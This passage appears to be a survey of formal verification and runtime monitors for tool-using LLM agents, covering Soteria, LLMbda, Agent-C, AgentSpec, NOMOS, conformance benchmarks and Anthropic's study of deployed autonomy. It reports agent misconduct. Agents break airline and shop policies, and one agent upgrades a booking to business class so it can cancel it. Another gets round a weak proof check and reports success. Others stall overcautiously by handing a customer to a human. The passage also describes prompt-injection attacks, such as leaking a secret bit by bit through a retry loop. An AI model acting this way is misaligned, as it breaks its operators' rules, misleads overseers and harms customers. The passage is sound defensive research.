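The technique also fails when an action needs an answer from outside. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and decide later whether to really send it if the program needs to see the reply first. Agents constantly need such answers. An airline's agent, for example, can't decide whether to cancel a booking until it has retrieved the booking from the database. A monitor can check each call as the agent makes it, but checking further ahead requires a written statement of what the agent intends to do.

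### A plan that a prover can check

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, have the model write a plan in a small formal language before it calls any tool. A program then tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules. Their main example is an airline customer who wants to cancel a reservation. The airline forbids cancellation if any flight on the reservation has already flown, so the agent must check this first. As a formula, the rule is:

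`∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true`

For every call c that cancels a reservation, there must be an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation (`rid` is its number) and confirmed that no flight had flown. In this simplified example, the airline also allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The model proposes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
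2. Work out how many hours have passed since the booking.
3. If the number is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, stop without cancelling.
4. Cancel the reservation and finish.

The conditions in step 3 are guards, like those in a Gwendolen plan. Soteria translates the plan into logical statements for Dafny, an automatic program verifier. For each step s, Soteria maintains a formula Σ(s) that describes everything known when the plan reaches that step, and uses it in three checks.

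Each tool has a contract with a precondition that must hold before a call and a postcondition that the tool guarantees afterwards. A payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. For each call under a guard g, Dafny must prove that Σ(s) ∧ g implies the tool's precondition.

**Progress** means that the plan never gets stuck. Every step before the end must be reachable, meaning that some values satisfy Σ(s), and at least one guard must always be true there. The plan above passes because every number is either at most 24 or greater than 24. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would satisfy neither guard, and the plan would get stuck.

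**Policy.** Soteria adds a list of calls for each tool that the rules mention, with the time order, inputs and result of each call. Wherever the plan can end, Dafny must prove that these lists satisfy every rule. On the path through step 4, the list of cancellations has one entry and the list of flown-status checks has none. The call c′ that the rule requires does not exist, so the proof fails. (The path that stops without cancelling is fine, because the rule says nothing about runs without a cancellation.)

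Soteria then reports the failed rule to the model and requests another plan, with up to eight retries. A correct plan checks the flown status before cancelling and stops if the answer is no. The policy check can also follow values through the plan, for example to make sure that a refund amount comes from the reservation rather than from the model.

Proving that a plan obeys the rules doesn't ensure that the model will follow it. Soteria's normal mode gives the model the remaining steps as guidance and lets it call any tool. Some plans also go ahead only partly proved after the retries run out. A monitor therefore adds each proposed call to the record of what has happened and tests whether the result obeys the rules. If the model tries to cancel straight after the lookup, the monitor blocks the call and names the missing check. Once the model has made that check and received the right answer,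 the monitor allows the same call.

This gives the agent more freedom than strict adherence to the plan would. If the customer also asks about a second reservation, the model can look it up even though the plan doesn't mention it, because no rule forbids it. He and his colleagues also built a strict mode for high-stakes work, which would block this harmless lookup.

One rule requires an agent that has written a file to read it back afterwards. Dafny can prove in advance that every successful path through the plan includes this step, which blocking alone cannot guarantee. The monitor also checks for unfinished duties when the task ends, so the agent must read the file back by then.

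### How well Soteria worked

He et al. tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop, and 43 with files, documents and command lines. They used four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) and compared Soteria with three existing safeguards and with no safeguard. Soteria reached 100% conformance with every model on every set of tasks. None of the alternatives exceeded 93% on any set.

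The perfect score comes from the monitor, which blocks calls under the same rules that the test uses to count violations. The proofs contributed much less to conformance, as He and colleagues found when they added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Conformance on airline tasks | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without a proof | 74% | 54% |
| Plan with a proof | 80% | 56% |
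| Proved plan built from ready-made procedures | 80% | 58% |
| The same with the monitor | 100% | 100% |

The ready-made procedures are smaller plans, such as one for cancelling and one for refunding, that Dafny has already checked and the model can use like tools. They made plans much easier to prove, with 65 of 68 passing within the permitted attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

Soteria also raised the agents' success rate, which He and colleagues define as the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule. It was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative, depending on the model and the tasks. Averaged over the twelve combinations, it was about 47%, compared with 27%.

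Part of this gain follows from the definition of success, because a task completed with a violation counts as a failure, and an agent that breaks no rules avoids those failures. But with Claude Opus 4.6 in the shop, the plans also helped with the work itself. Even if violations are ignored, the model completed 54% of the tasks without a safeguard, compared with 90% under Soteria. Without the safeguard, it was often too cautious. In one task, it made eleven calls to gather everything it needed for an exchange, then passed the customer to a human, although it was allowed to make the exchange itself. With a plan that specified the exchange, it went ahead.

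On the file and document tasks, however, Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer tasks with Soteria (19%) than without a safeguard (30%, ignoring violations). When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times on GPT-5.4-mini with fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 51% and the best alternative 48%, a difference within the margin of error. The abstract's claim that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off" is therefore true of only some of these tasks.

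### People still had to check the rules

A language model drafted the formulas from the written policies, and He and colleagues then went through each policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks, which needed 24, 33 and 41 formulas. While auditing the results later, they corrected some formulas that misstated the policy and added missing ones.

One example from He and colleagues suggests that their formulas can still accept a workaround they say the policy forbids. The airline's full policy also allows business-class reservations to be cancelled, whatever the booking time. In one run without a safeguard, the agent upgraded a customer to business class and then cancelled the reservation. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, although the benchmark's automatic scorer gave it full marks. But their formula for this rule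 only requires an earlier lookup that showed business class. An agent could satisfy both formulas on cancellation by upgrading the seat, looking up the reservation again, confirming that no flight had flown, and then cancelling. Dafny could then prove that a plan containing the workaround complies with the formulas.

The proofs also assume that the tools satisfy their contracts. Soteria aborts a run if a tool returns a result that violates the tool's postcondition. But if the flown-status tool reports that no flight has flown when one has, Soteria can't distinguish that result from a correct one, and the agent cancels the reservation on the basis of a valid proof.

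### A theorem about secrets and untrusted text

Soteria's rules concern single runs, so they can't express that a secret doesn't influence what an agent sends. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, address this limitation with the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for writing agents. They proved their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

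The main concern is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was only meant to read, such as an email. In LLMbda, every value carries a label that records whether it is untrusted, secret, both or neither. If a program combines two values, the result carries the labels of both. Similarly, once untrusted text enters the agent's conversation with the model, the model's replies are untrusted too, including any code in them. A program can avoid this by reading an email in a temporary copy of the conversation. Tools can check labels before they act, so a payment tool might accept only trusted account numbers.

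This kind of tracking is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL, an earlier defence that also tracks where data came from. In their example, a program sets a public variable `rich` to true, then changes it to false unless the customer's bank balance is high. If the balance is high, the variable is left unchanged and never gets the "secret" label, so the program can use it to decide whether to email an attacker. LLMbda rules out such leaks by stopping a run when a decision based on a secret would alter a public conversation.

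The theorem considers an observer who may see only values with certain labels. Take two starting points that look the same to this observer and differ only in hidden data. If every run finished and the model always gave the same replies, the theorem would simply say that the observer sees the same result in both cases. But the model's replies are random, and some runs get blocked or never finish. The theorem therefore compares probabilities. Let μ and ν give the probability of each visible result from the two starting points. Then some ω must exist such that:

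- ω(q) is at least as large as μ(q) and ν(q) for every result q,
- the values of ω add up to at most 1.

Suppose the observer sees "yes" half the time with one secret and "no" half the time with another, and the remaining runs never finish. The theorem allows this, because ω can assign 0.5 to each answer. It would not allow 60% for each, because ω would then have to add up to 1.2. If all runs finish, μ and ν must be identical. In general, the difference between the two distributions (half the sum of the absolute gaps between their probabilities) is at most the probability that a run does not finish, averaged over the two secrets.

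Whether a run finishes can therefore reveal some information. This may be tolerable once, but not if other software restarts the agent whenever it fails. CaMeL had a retry loop outside the part it tracked, and Garby and colleagues describe how an attacker could use the loop to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

The theorem covers every program in the calculus, including code that the model generates and runs partway through a task. It therefore doesn't require the program to be fixed in advance, which is the first assumption that Barke and Murali say agents break. It also assumes nothing about the model's replies, so it holds even if an attacker controls every reply. The theorem applies to the interpreter that actually runs the agent, which is itself written in Lean.

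The proof does not cover agents written in other languages. It also does not cover an outside database that the program calls, because the calculus assumes that all data sources are inside the program. In their tests, Garby and colleagues wrote the bank's tools as LLMbda functions. Someone also has to label each source correctly and put the right tests in the tools.

### The exception that practical agents need

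Some tasks, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file, require an agent to act on untrusted text. LLMbda has a command, `endorse`, that marks an untrusted value as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing a value weakens only the guarantee about trust and leaves secrets as well protected as before.

Garby and colleagues built a banking agent and tested it with three models on 16 tasks, each combined with 9 attacks and repeated three times. The attacker succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs under attack. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's text. The agent had endorsed the contents, so its labels did not trigger a refusal.

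Without `endorse`, the agent also resisted this attack, but it completed fewer tasks. With the model Qwen3.7-plus and no attack, completion fell from 75% to 63%. In about two-thirds of the combinations, the attack required tools that the agent's plan would never have used, so the agent would generally have resisted without any labels. Both successful attacks came from the remaining third, which is the real test of the tracking.

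With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the tasks when nobody attacked it, compared with 38% for CaMeL with its policy checks on. Both figures are rough because there were only 16 different tasks, but they suggest that an agent with a proved guarantee can still be useful.

### What proof costs now

The traditional objection to such proofs is that they take too much work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the usual example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and people with rare skills spent 20 person-years writing 200,000 lines of proof to show that the code was correct, or about half a day per line of code.

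AI has quickly changed how such proofs are written. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a compiler that translates programs into machine code while they run, with a proof that extends to the machine code itself. AI agents, guided by one researcher, wrote the compiler, the tests and all the proofs in four weeks. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes the verification of xv6, a small teaching operating system. The verification took 102 days, 6,058 human prompts and less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of renting cloud computers.

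The $3,000 understates the cost because it excludes people's time and reflects flat-rate subscriptions. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), in which AI agents turned proofs from papers into machine-checked ones for about $140 each, lists the prices paid per token (a fragment of a word). At those prices, the xv6 project's output and newly processed input would have cost about $18,000, not counting the much larger amount of text that the model reread from storage. How to lower such fees is the first research question in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026), which compares the costs of two proof-writing agents.

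The programs around a language model that most need proof are far smaller than an operating system. They include a monitor that checks a few dozen rules before each tool call, and the code that passes calls from the model to its tools. For programs this small, the effort required is no longer a good reason to go without a proof.

Writing these proofs still depends on human expertise. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a human expert designing the proof for one part of a compiler and a model adapting it to similar parts. It warns that people need experience of writing proofs to guide and correct the model, and that they will get less of it if models write the proofs.

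### What cheaper proof leaves untouched

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) points out that AI has made proofs easier to produce but not, by itself, easier to trust. A computer can check that a proof is valid, whoever or whatever wrote it, but not that the theorem is the one people needed.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes failures in security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One program encoded data correctly for only one of the settings it was meant to support. Another mixed up the order of values when deriving a cryptographic key, and still passed every proof. Test cases, trials with other programs, and people reading the specifications revealed such defects, though these methods are weaker than proof. In one failure, the proof was correct but nobody had specified the property that mattered. In another case, the agent got around a weak check and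 reported success.

As computers take over checking proofs, people are shifting to checking whether the formal statements match what was intended. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, the reviewers let the computer check the proofs and concentrated on whether the theorems and definitions matched the original paper. For the airline's agent, reviewers would compare each formula with the airline's policy, and the policy with what the airline and its customers need. Language models can help with the first comparison, as they did for Soteria, but someone with authority over the policy has to decide whether it meets those needs.

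Proofs are also limited to what they describe. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified data-compression program with many unusual inputs and found a memory error. The error was in the Lean runtime, the software on which verified Lean programs run, and the proof did not cover it. The LLMbda interpreter runs on Lean too, so its theorems also depend on software they don't describe.

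These proofs also don't cover how well the model chooses among the permitted actions. If a customer asks for a cheap flight and the rules permit forty flights, a monitor will accept even the most expensive one.

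## Controlled tests of specified limits

In controlled tests, researchers run language-model agents on fixed tasks and count how often the agents break a rule and how often they finish the task. The results depend heavily on whether the agent only reads the rules or a monitor enforces them.

### Rules that the agent only reads

The simplest way to limit an agent is to put the rules in its instructions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested this as the comparison case for a monitor of their own. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays a customer of a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). The agent had the company's policy in its prompt. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks for each company in which a hostile customer wants something the policy forbids. The table shows the conformance of three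 models:

| Model | Shop, ordinary customers | Shop, hostile customers | Airline, ordinary customers | Airline, hostile customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 24% | 70% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 71% | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38% | 71% | 35% | 84% |

The two larger models mostly followed the shop's rules with ordinary customers, but they broke an airline rule in about three out of ten runs. One hostile customer had paid by credit card and wanted the refund sent to a PayPal account. The policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal.

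Qwen3-32B did better with hostile customers than with ordinary ones, probably because the hostile conversations were shorter and gave it fewer chances to break a rule. Each hostile set had only 17 tasks, so one task changes the figure by about six points. All three models date from 2025, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about current agents.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a later version of the same benchmark and counted individual tool calls instead of whole runs. Their agent, running on the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, broke an airline rule in 66% of the 353 calls that changed something. Most often, it made a change without first getting the customer's confirmation. The 66% figure assumes that every change needs its own "yes". If one "yes" covers all the changes the agent has just announced, the figure drops to 37%, so more than two-fifths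 of the violations depend on how the reader interprets one sentence of the policy.

### A written specification for a team

A team of agents can neglect a requirement that a single agent would take seriously. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

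No program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and the teams chose to miss more cases than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. With the two least capable models, the gap was about five points or less.

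Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked, running each combination of model and design about 30 times. Averaged over the models, detection rose by 15 points when the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work. It rose by 26 points when one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and by 32 points when both changes were made. The specification alone helped some models much more than others.

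To see why, they had a language model search the transcripts for signs that any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the missed cases and tried to fix them. These behaviours accounted for 76% of the gain from the safety lead but only 6% of the gain from the specification. The specification apparently made the programmers more cautious in their own parts, but it didn't make anyone more likely to test the finished program.

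On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gaps were smaller, at 3 to 17 points. Adding both the specification and the safety lead closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, for which about half remained. The agents could not meet both goals in either task, so these experiments measure which goal a team favours, not how often it would break a rule it could have kept.

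### Three languages for monitors

A monitor can refuse a tool call whatever the model has made of its instructions. In AgentSpec, a rule language from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. One of their examples is:

`trigger Transfer check !is_to_family_member enforce user_inspection`

When the agent is about to transfer money, the monitor checks whether the recipient is outside the family (the exclamation mark means "not"). If so, it asks the user to approve the transfer. The monitor can also respond by stopping the agent, carrying out a predefined action or having the model reconsider.

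In one test, a simulated household robot received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of them, depending on the type of hazard. With AgentSpec, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. Wang and colleagues had written the rules from descriptions of the same hazards, so the result is stronger evidence that AgentSpec can express such rules than that people will think of them. They also showed OpenAI's o1 a tenth of the cases and had it write rules. Those rules caught 71% of the household hazards and, in a separate test, 87% of risky computer programs.

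Kamath and colleagues designed their monitor, Agent-C, for rules about the sequence of actions. One such rule lets the shop's agent look up an order only if an earlier call successfully found the customer by email address. The order must also exist and belong to that customer. As printed, the rule is stricter than the shop's policy, which also lets customers identify themselves by name and postcode. A monitor with only this rule would block order lookups for customers who identify themselves that way.

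When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to determine whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. A rule that requires a later action, such as closing a file, therefore doesn't block the calls before it. If the model tries to finish before taking a required action, the run ends in an error.

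With Agent-C, conformance was 100% for every model and every set of tasks. The share of ordinary tasks completed without breaking a rule varied much more:

| Model and company | Rules only in the prompt | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, shop | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 26% | 53% |
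| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17% | 36% |

Qwen3-32B improved the most, since it had broken the most rules and could now try again after each refused call. But every model still failed more than half of the airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B on those tasks with AgentSpec. With AgentSpec, conformance was only 79%, yet the agent completed slightly more tasks within the rules (39%) than it did with Agent-C.

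Somebody has to write the rules for either monitor. NOMOS, the system that Yu and colleagues built, has a language model extract them from the written policy. From the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", it produced a rule with three main parts:

- **Type:** forbidden.
- **Condition:** `cabin_is_basic_economy`.
- **Tool:** `update_reservation_flights`.

The monitor refuses any call to that tool when the reservation is in basic economy. It reads the cabin class from the results of earlier tool calls and ignores the agent's statements about it.

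Many of the extracted rules would not have worked. One required the shop's agent to identify the customer before doing anything else but blocked the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have started. NOMOS finds such defects by comparing each rule with the list of available tools, which needs neither a solver nor a language model. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. When Yu and colleagues turned these checks off in a separate trial, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

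### When the monitor's rules also keep the score

Agent-C's perfect conformance, like Soteria's, follows almost entirely from using the same rules to block calls and to count violations. Kamath and colleagues proved that a compliant trace stays compliant when an approved call is added. The 100% score is still a useful check on the software, because a serious bug would probably have lowered it, but it can't be used to detect a missing or mistranslated rule.

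Yu and colleagues avoided this circularity by scoring NOMOS with a separate set of handwritten rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop. Under these rules, NOMOS reduced violations from 66% to 2.6% of the airline calls that changed something, and from 31% to 6.9% of such calls for the shop. Only one of the shop's 40 remaining violations broke a rule that NOMOS enforced. Scoring with NOMOS's own rules would therefore have given the shop a violation rate of 0.2%.

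About half of those 40 violations were of two clauses that NOMOS had no rule for, one on where refunds may go and the other on exchanging an item for itself. Coverage of the written policy is therefore worth reporting separately. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 in the shop's. The hand-written rules did not cover every sentence either, so even the better score leaves out some violations.

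Separate sets of rules can also share a mistake. The airline lets basic-economy passengers move to a better cabin as long as they keep the same flights, but the NOMOS rule about basic economy omits this exception. In a sample of refusals from otherwise successful runs, the rule had blocked 15 calls, all attempts to change only the cabin, though other clauses may have forbidden some of them. The hand-written rules omitted the exception too, so comparing the two sets did not reveal the error. Yu and colleagues found it by having another language model judge the refusals against the full policy, then checking where that model disagreed with the monitor.

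Task success is harder to inflate, particularly if it counts only tasks that the agent completes without a violation. With NOMOS, the share of such tasks rose from 32% to 48% for the airline and from 41% to 48% for the shop. The shop's gain almost disappears if one "yes" may cover several changes, but the airline's remains. The airline's agent made only a third as many changes with NOMOS. Its higher success rate shows that many of the blocked changes had been hindering its tasks, whereas a low violation rate alone could have meant that the agent had stopped doing its job.

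### Needless blocks

Monitors also stop harmless actions. In a test of AgentSpec on risky programming requests, the monitor flagged 333 programs for approval. Wang and colleagues judged 58 of them (17%) harmless, although every request in the test was meant to be dangerous.

A needless block can come from a rule that contradicts the policy. A telephone company's policy required checking that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. NOMOS turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by applying the rule to recordings of an agent that had worked without a monitor. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that ended successfully. Such a replay needs no new tests, but it can't show what the agent would have done after being blocked.

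Even a correctly translated rule can be too strict for the work. Yu and colleagues wrote security policies for AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The central rule was that an agent may send or change something only if the user has named the recipient or target, with an exception for people the user has paid before. The cost varied widely between the four sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Successful attacks, no monitor | Successful attacks, NOMOS | Harmless tasks completed, no monitor | Harmless tasks completed, NOMOS |
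|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10% | 4% | 75% | 70% |
| Banking | 47% | 0% | 79% | 71% |
| Office files, email and calendar | 7% | 0% | 88% | 65% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 71% | 0% | 91% | 14% |

The agent loses the most usefulness when its ordinary tasks require it to act on information it has read. In one banking task, the user asks it to pay a bill stored in a file, and the account number appears only in that file. The monitor blocks the payment, just as it would if an attacker had changed the number. This follows the written policy but needlessly stops a payment the user requested. The remedy is to change the policy or have the user confirm the account.

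General-purpose rules avoid the work of writing a policy for each company, but they can raise many false alarms. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026) applied general-purpose rules about matters such as payments and data exports to recorded AgentDojo runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs (36 of 123).

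At those rates, nearly all flags would be false alarms where attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, then out of 100,000 runs the rules would flag about 70 of the 100 attacks and about 29,000 harmless runs. Only one flagged run in roughly 420 would be a real attack. How much that matters depends on what happens after a run is flagged. Kekatos and colleagues never ran the agent with the rules in force, so the study doesn't show how many harmless tasks would have failed.

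### Guards against stale information

Needless blocks can also occur when the world changes between an agent's decision and its action. For instance, an agent reads that a copy of a database has passed its checks and decides to put the copy into use. Before it acts, someone changes the record. The change makes the action unsafe if it records a later failed check, but not if it only adds an audit entry.

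Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested three guards against this problem on 16 kinds of operation in a real database system. One guard refuses to act if a system-wide counter of changes has moved. Another refuses if the record itself has changed, and the third refuses only if a stated condition for the action no longer holds. All three stopped every unsafe action that the stated conditions covered. They differed in how they handled harmless changes, and in how they handled five further dangers that the conditions left out:

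| What the guard checks | Harmless changes after which it blocked | Unlisted dangers it let through |
|---|---|---|
| System-wide counter | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| Version of the record | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| Stated conditions | 0% | 5 of 5 |

The version guard blocked after 80% of the harmless changes because the experiment was designed so that 1,280 of the 1,600 touched the record. It blocked after all of those and none of the others, so its rate in practice would depend on how often harmless edits touch the records that agents use.

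The guard with stated conditions looks best only when no condition is missing. In one of the five unlisted cases, an approval expired just before the agent granted a user new access rights. The guard let the action through because its conditions required an approval but didn't cover expiry. The version guard stopped the action because the expiry had changed the record. The strictness that makes the version guard block some actions needlessly also gives some protection against dangers that nobody listed.

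The version guard also depends on where it gets the version number. When Zheng and colleagues took the number from the language model's proposal, the guard let through unsafe actions in 4.9% of decisions. Some models had miscopied the number, and the wrong number sometimes matched the changed record. When the software itself recorded the version the agent had read, the guard let through no unsafe actions.

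The information an agent receives after a refusal affects what it does next. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations after blocking an unsafe action. The models tried the action again 48% of the time when they learned only that the record had changed and then saw a possibly outdated copy of it, compared with 1.6% when they saw the current record and the condition that had failed.

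### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent breaks a limit with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a violation is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Soteria's test had 207 tasks, and 207 independent trials without a violation give an upper bound of about 1.4% on the violation rate. This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because an agent that breaks a rule in one task out of 100 would still get through 207 tasks without a violation about one time in eight.

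A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a violation. For an agent that serves 10,000 customers a day, that bound still allows an average of one violation a day. If one violation occurs during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the testers need about 47,000 trials to get back to 1 in 10,000.

Test runs are often not independent because testers reuse the same tasks. In the banking tests of NOMOS, none of 288 attacks succeeded, which would put an upper bound of about 1% on the attack success rate if the runs were independent. But Yu and colleagues ran each combination of 16 user tasks and 9 attacks twice. If an agent's weakness depends mainly on what the user has asked for, the 18 runs of one task will tend to have the same outcome. In the extreme case there are only 16 independent trials, and the bound is 17%.

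Repeating a test adds even less if the model tends to give the same answers. Kamath and colleagues ran each ordinary task three times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its conformance rate without a monitor was identical each time. It probably failed on much the same tasks, and if so, testers learn little more from the 345 runs with the shop than from the first 115.

Errors in the rules are another shared cause of failure. If the monitor has no rule about refunds, it will miss every request for a forbidden refund. A test with no such requests can run for 30,000 trials without a failure, but the resulting bound holds only if future tasks resemble the test tasks in kind and frequency. Attackers deliberately violate this condition, since they can repeat any request that works.

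The bound also covers only what the testers count as a failure. In 8 of the 288 banking runs, the agent sent money because an attacker's text told it to. The money went to people the user had paid before, which the policy allowed, and the benchmark recorded no successful attack.

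## Observation of deployed agents and incidents

Users of a deployed agent decide how much it may do without approval and can change the setting from one session to the next, whereas in a controlled test the researchers decide. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes what users of the company's Claude models did between late 2025 and early 2026.

Anthropic studied whole sessions of Claude Code, its own programming agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions and had to examine each one separately. The researchers could not read the conversations themselves for privacy reasons, so Claude made most of the judgments, such as whether a person was supervising.

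### How much autonomy users grant

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead choose to have all actions approved automatically, and they can interrupt the agent at any time. Anthropic measured interruptions per turn. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
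| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each action beforehand and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who has just approved a step has little reason to interrupt it. But experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. They may also be unusually heavy users who wanted auto-approval from the start. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day.

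In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not measure how many harmful actions users failed to stop, so a higher interruption rate does not prove that supervision works.

Some of the limits on autonomy came from the agent itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the public interface, however, humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none.

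### Why turn length is a poor measure of autonomy

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that the mix of sessions may have changed as new users doubled the user base by mid-February, and that people may have returned from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

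The length of a turn can change without any change in what the agent is allowed to do. Anthropic offers a mode for one model that generates output 2.5 times as fast, which would cut a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output to 18 minutes. Splitting the work among several agents also shortens a turn, and a more ambitious task lengthens it.

Turn length also leaves out the consequences of the agent's choices. An agent that spends 45 minutes testing a copy of a program has less autonomy, in the sense that matters to its owner, than one that can email every customer in ten seconds.

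The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not its only cause. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares its figures with an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But an agent that fails half the time is poorly suited to working unsupervised. Anthropic also warns that the two measures are not directly comparable, since METR's describes how difficult a task is for a person and Anthropic's describes how long the agent runs.

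### Rare actions that nobody can undo

Only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude also classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard and 73% as having a human involved in some way.

In a sample of almost a million calls, 0.8% is still about 8,000 irreversible actions. At that rate, an agent that made 500 calls a day would take four such actions daily. The average also gives most weight to agents that make many calls. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times and a programmer can usually restore the old version. An agent that handles refunds might make far fewer calls, but a much larger share of them could be irreversible.

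Claude inferred all this from the context of each call and could not reliably distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests. The analysis also left out groups of similar actions that too few customers performed, so an unusual and dangerous use could be missing.

### Specifying a limit that users can move

Evidence about an agent may no longer apply when users change how many of its steps require their approval. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action once in 1,000 steps, and a user who approves every step catches nine out of ten of these attempts. Forbidden actions then get through at a rate of one in 10,000 steps. If the user switches to auto-approval and stops watching, the rate rises to one in 1,000, although the agent has not changed. A conformance test is therefore evidence only about the approval setting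 the testers used.

A specification should say who may change the auto-approval setting, for which actions and for how long. For example, the owner of a programming agent could let experienced users auto-approve changes to files but require approval for every email. In ASL's terms, a user who switches on auto-approval exercises meta-autonomy, and the owner can attach norms to that act too. The trace should also record the setting at the time of each action. Otherwise, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the agent exceeded its permissions or the user had widened them.

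These settings will keep changing as people use agents more. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The February percentages are evidence that granted autonomy varies, but the current values are probably different.

### What developers disclose

An owner who widens an agent's permissions usually depends on its developer for evidence that this is safe. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence on 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, web-browsing agents and tools for automating office work. They searched public sources up to 31 December 2025 and did not test the agents.

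| What they looked for | What they found for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | No results disclosed for 25 |
| Safety testing by outsiders | Documented for 3, no information for 23 |
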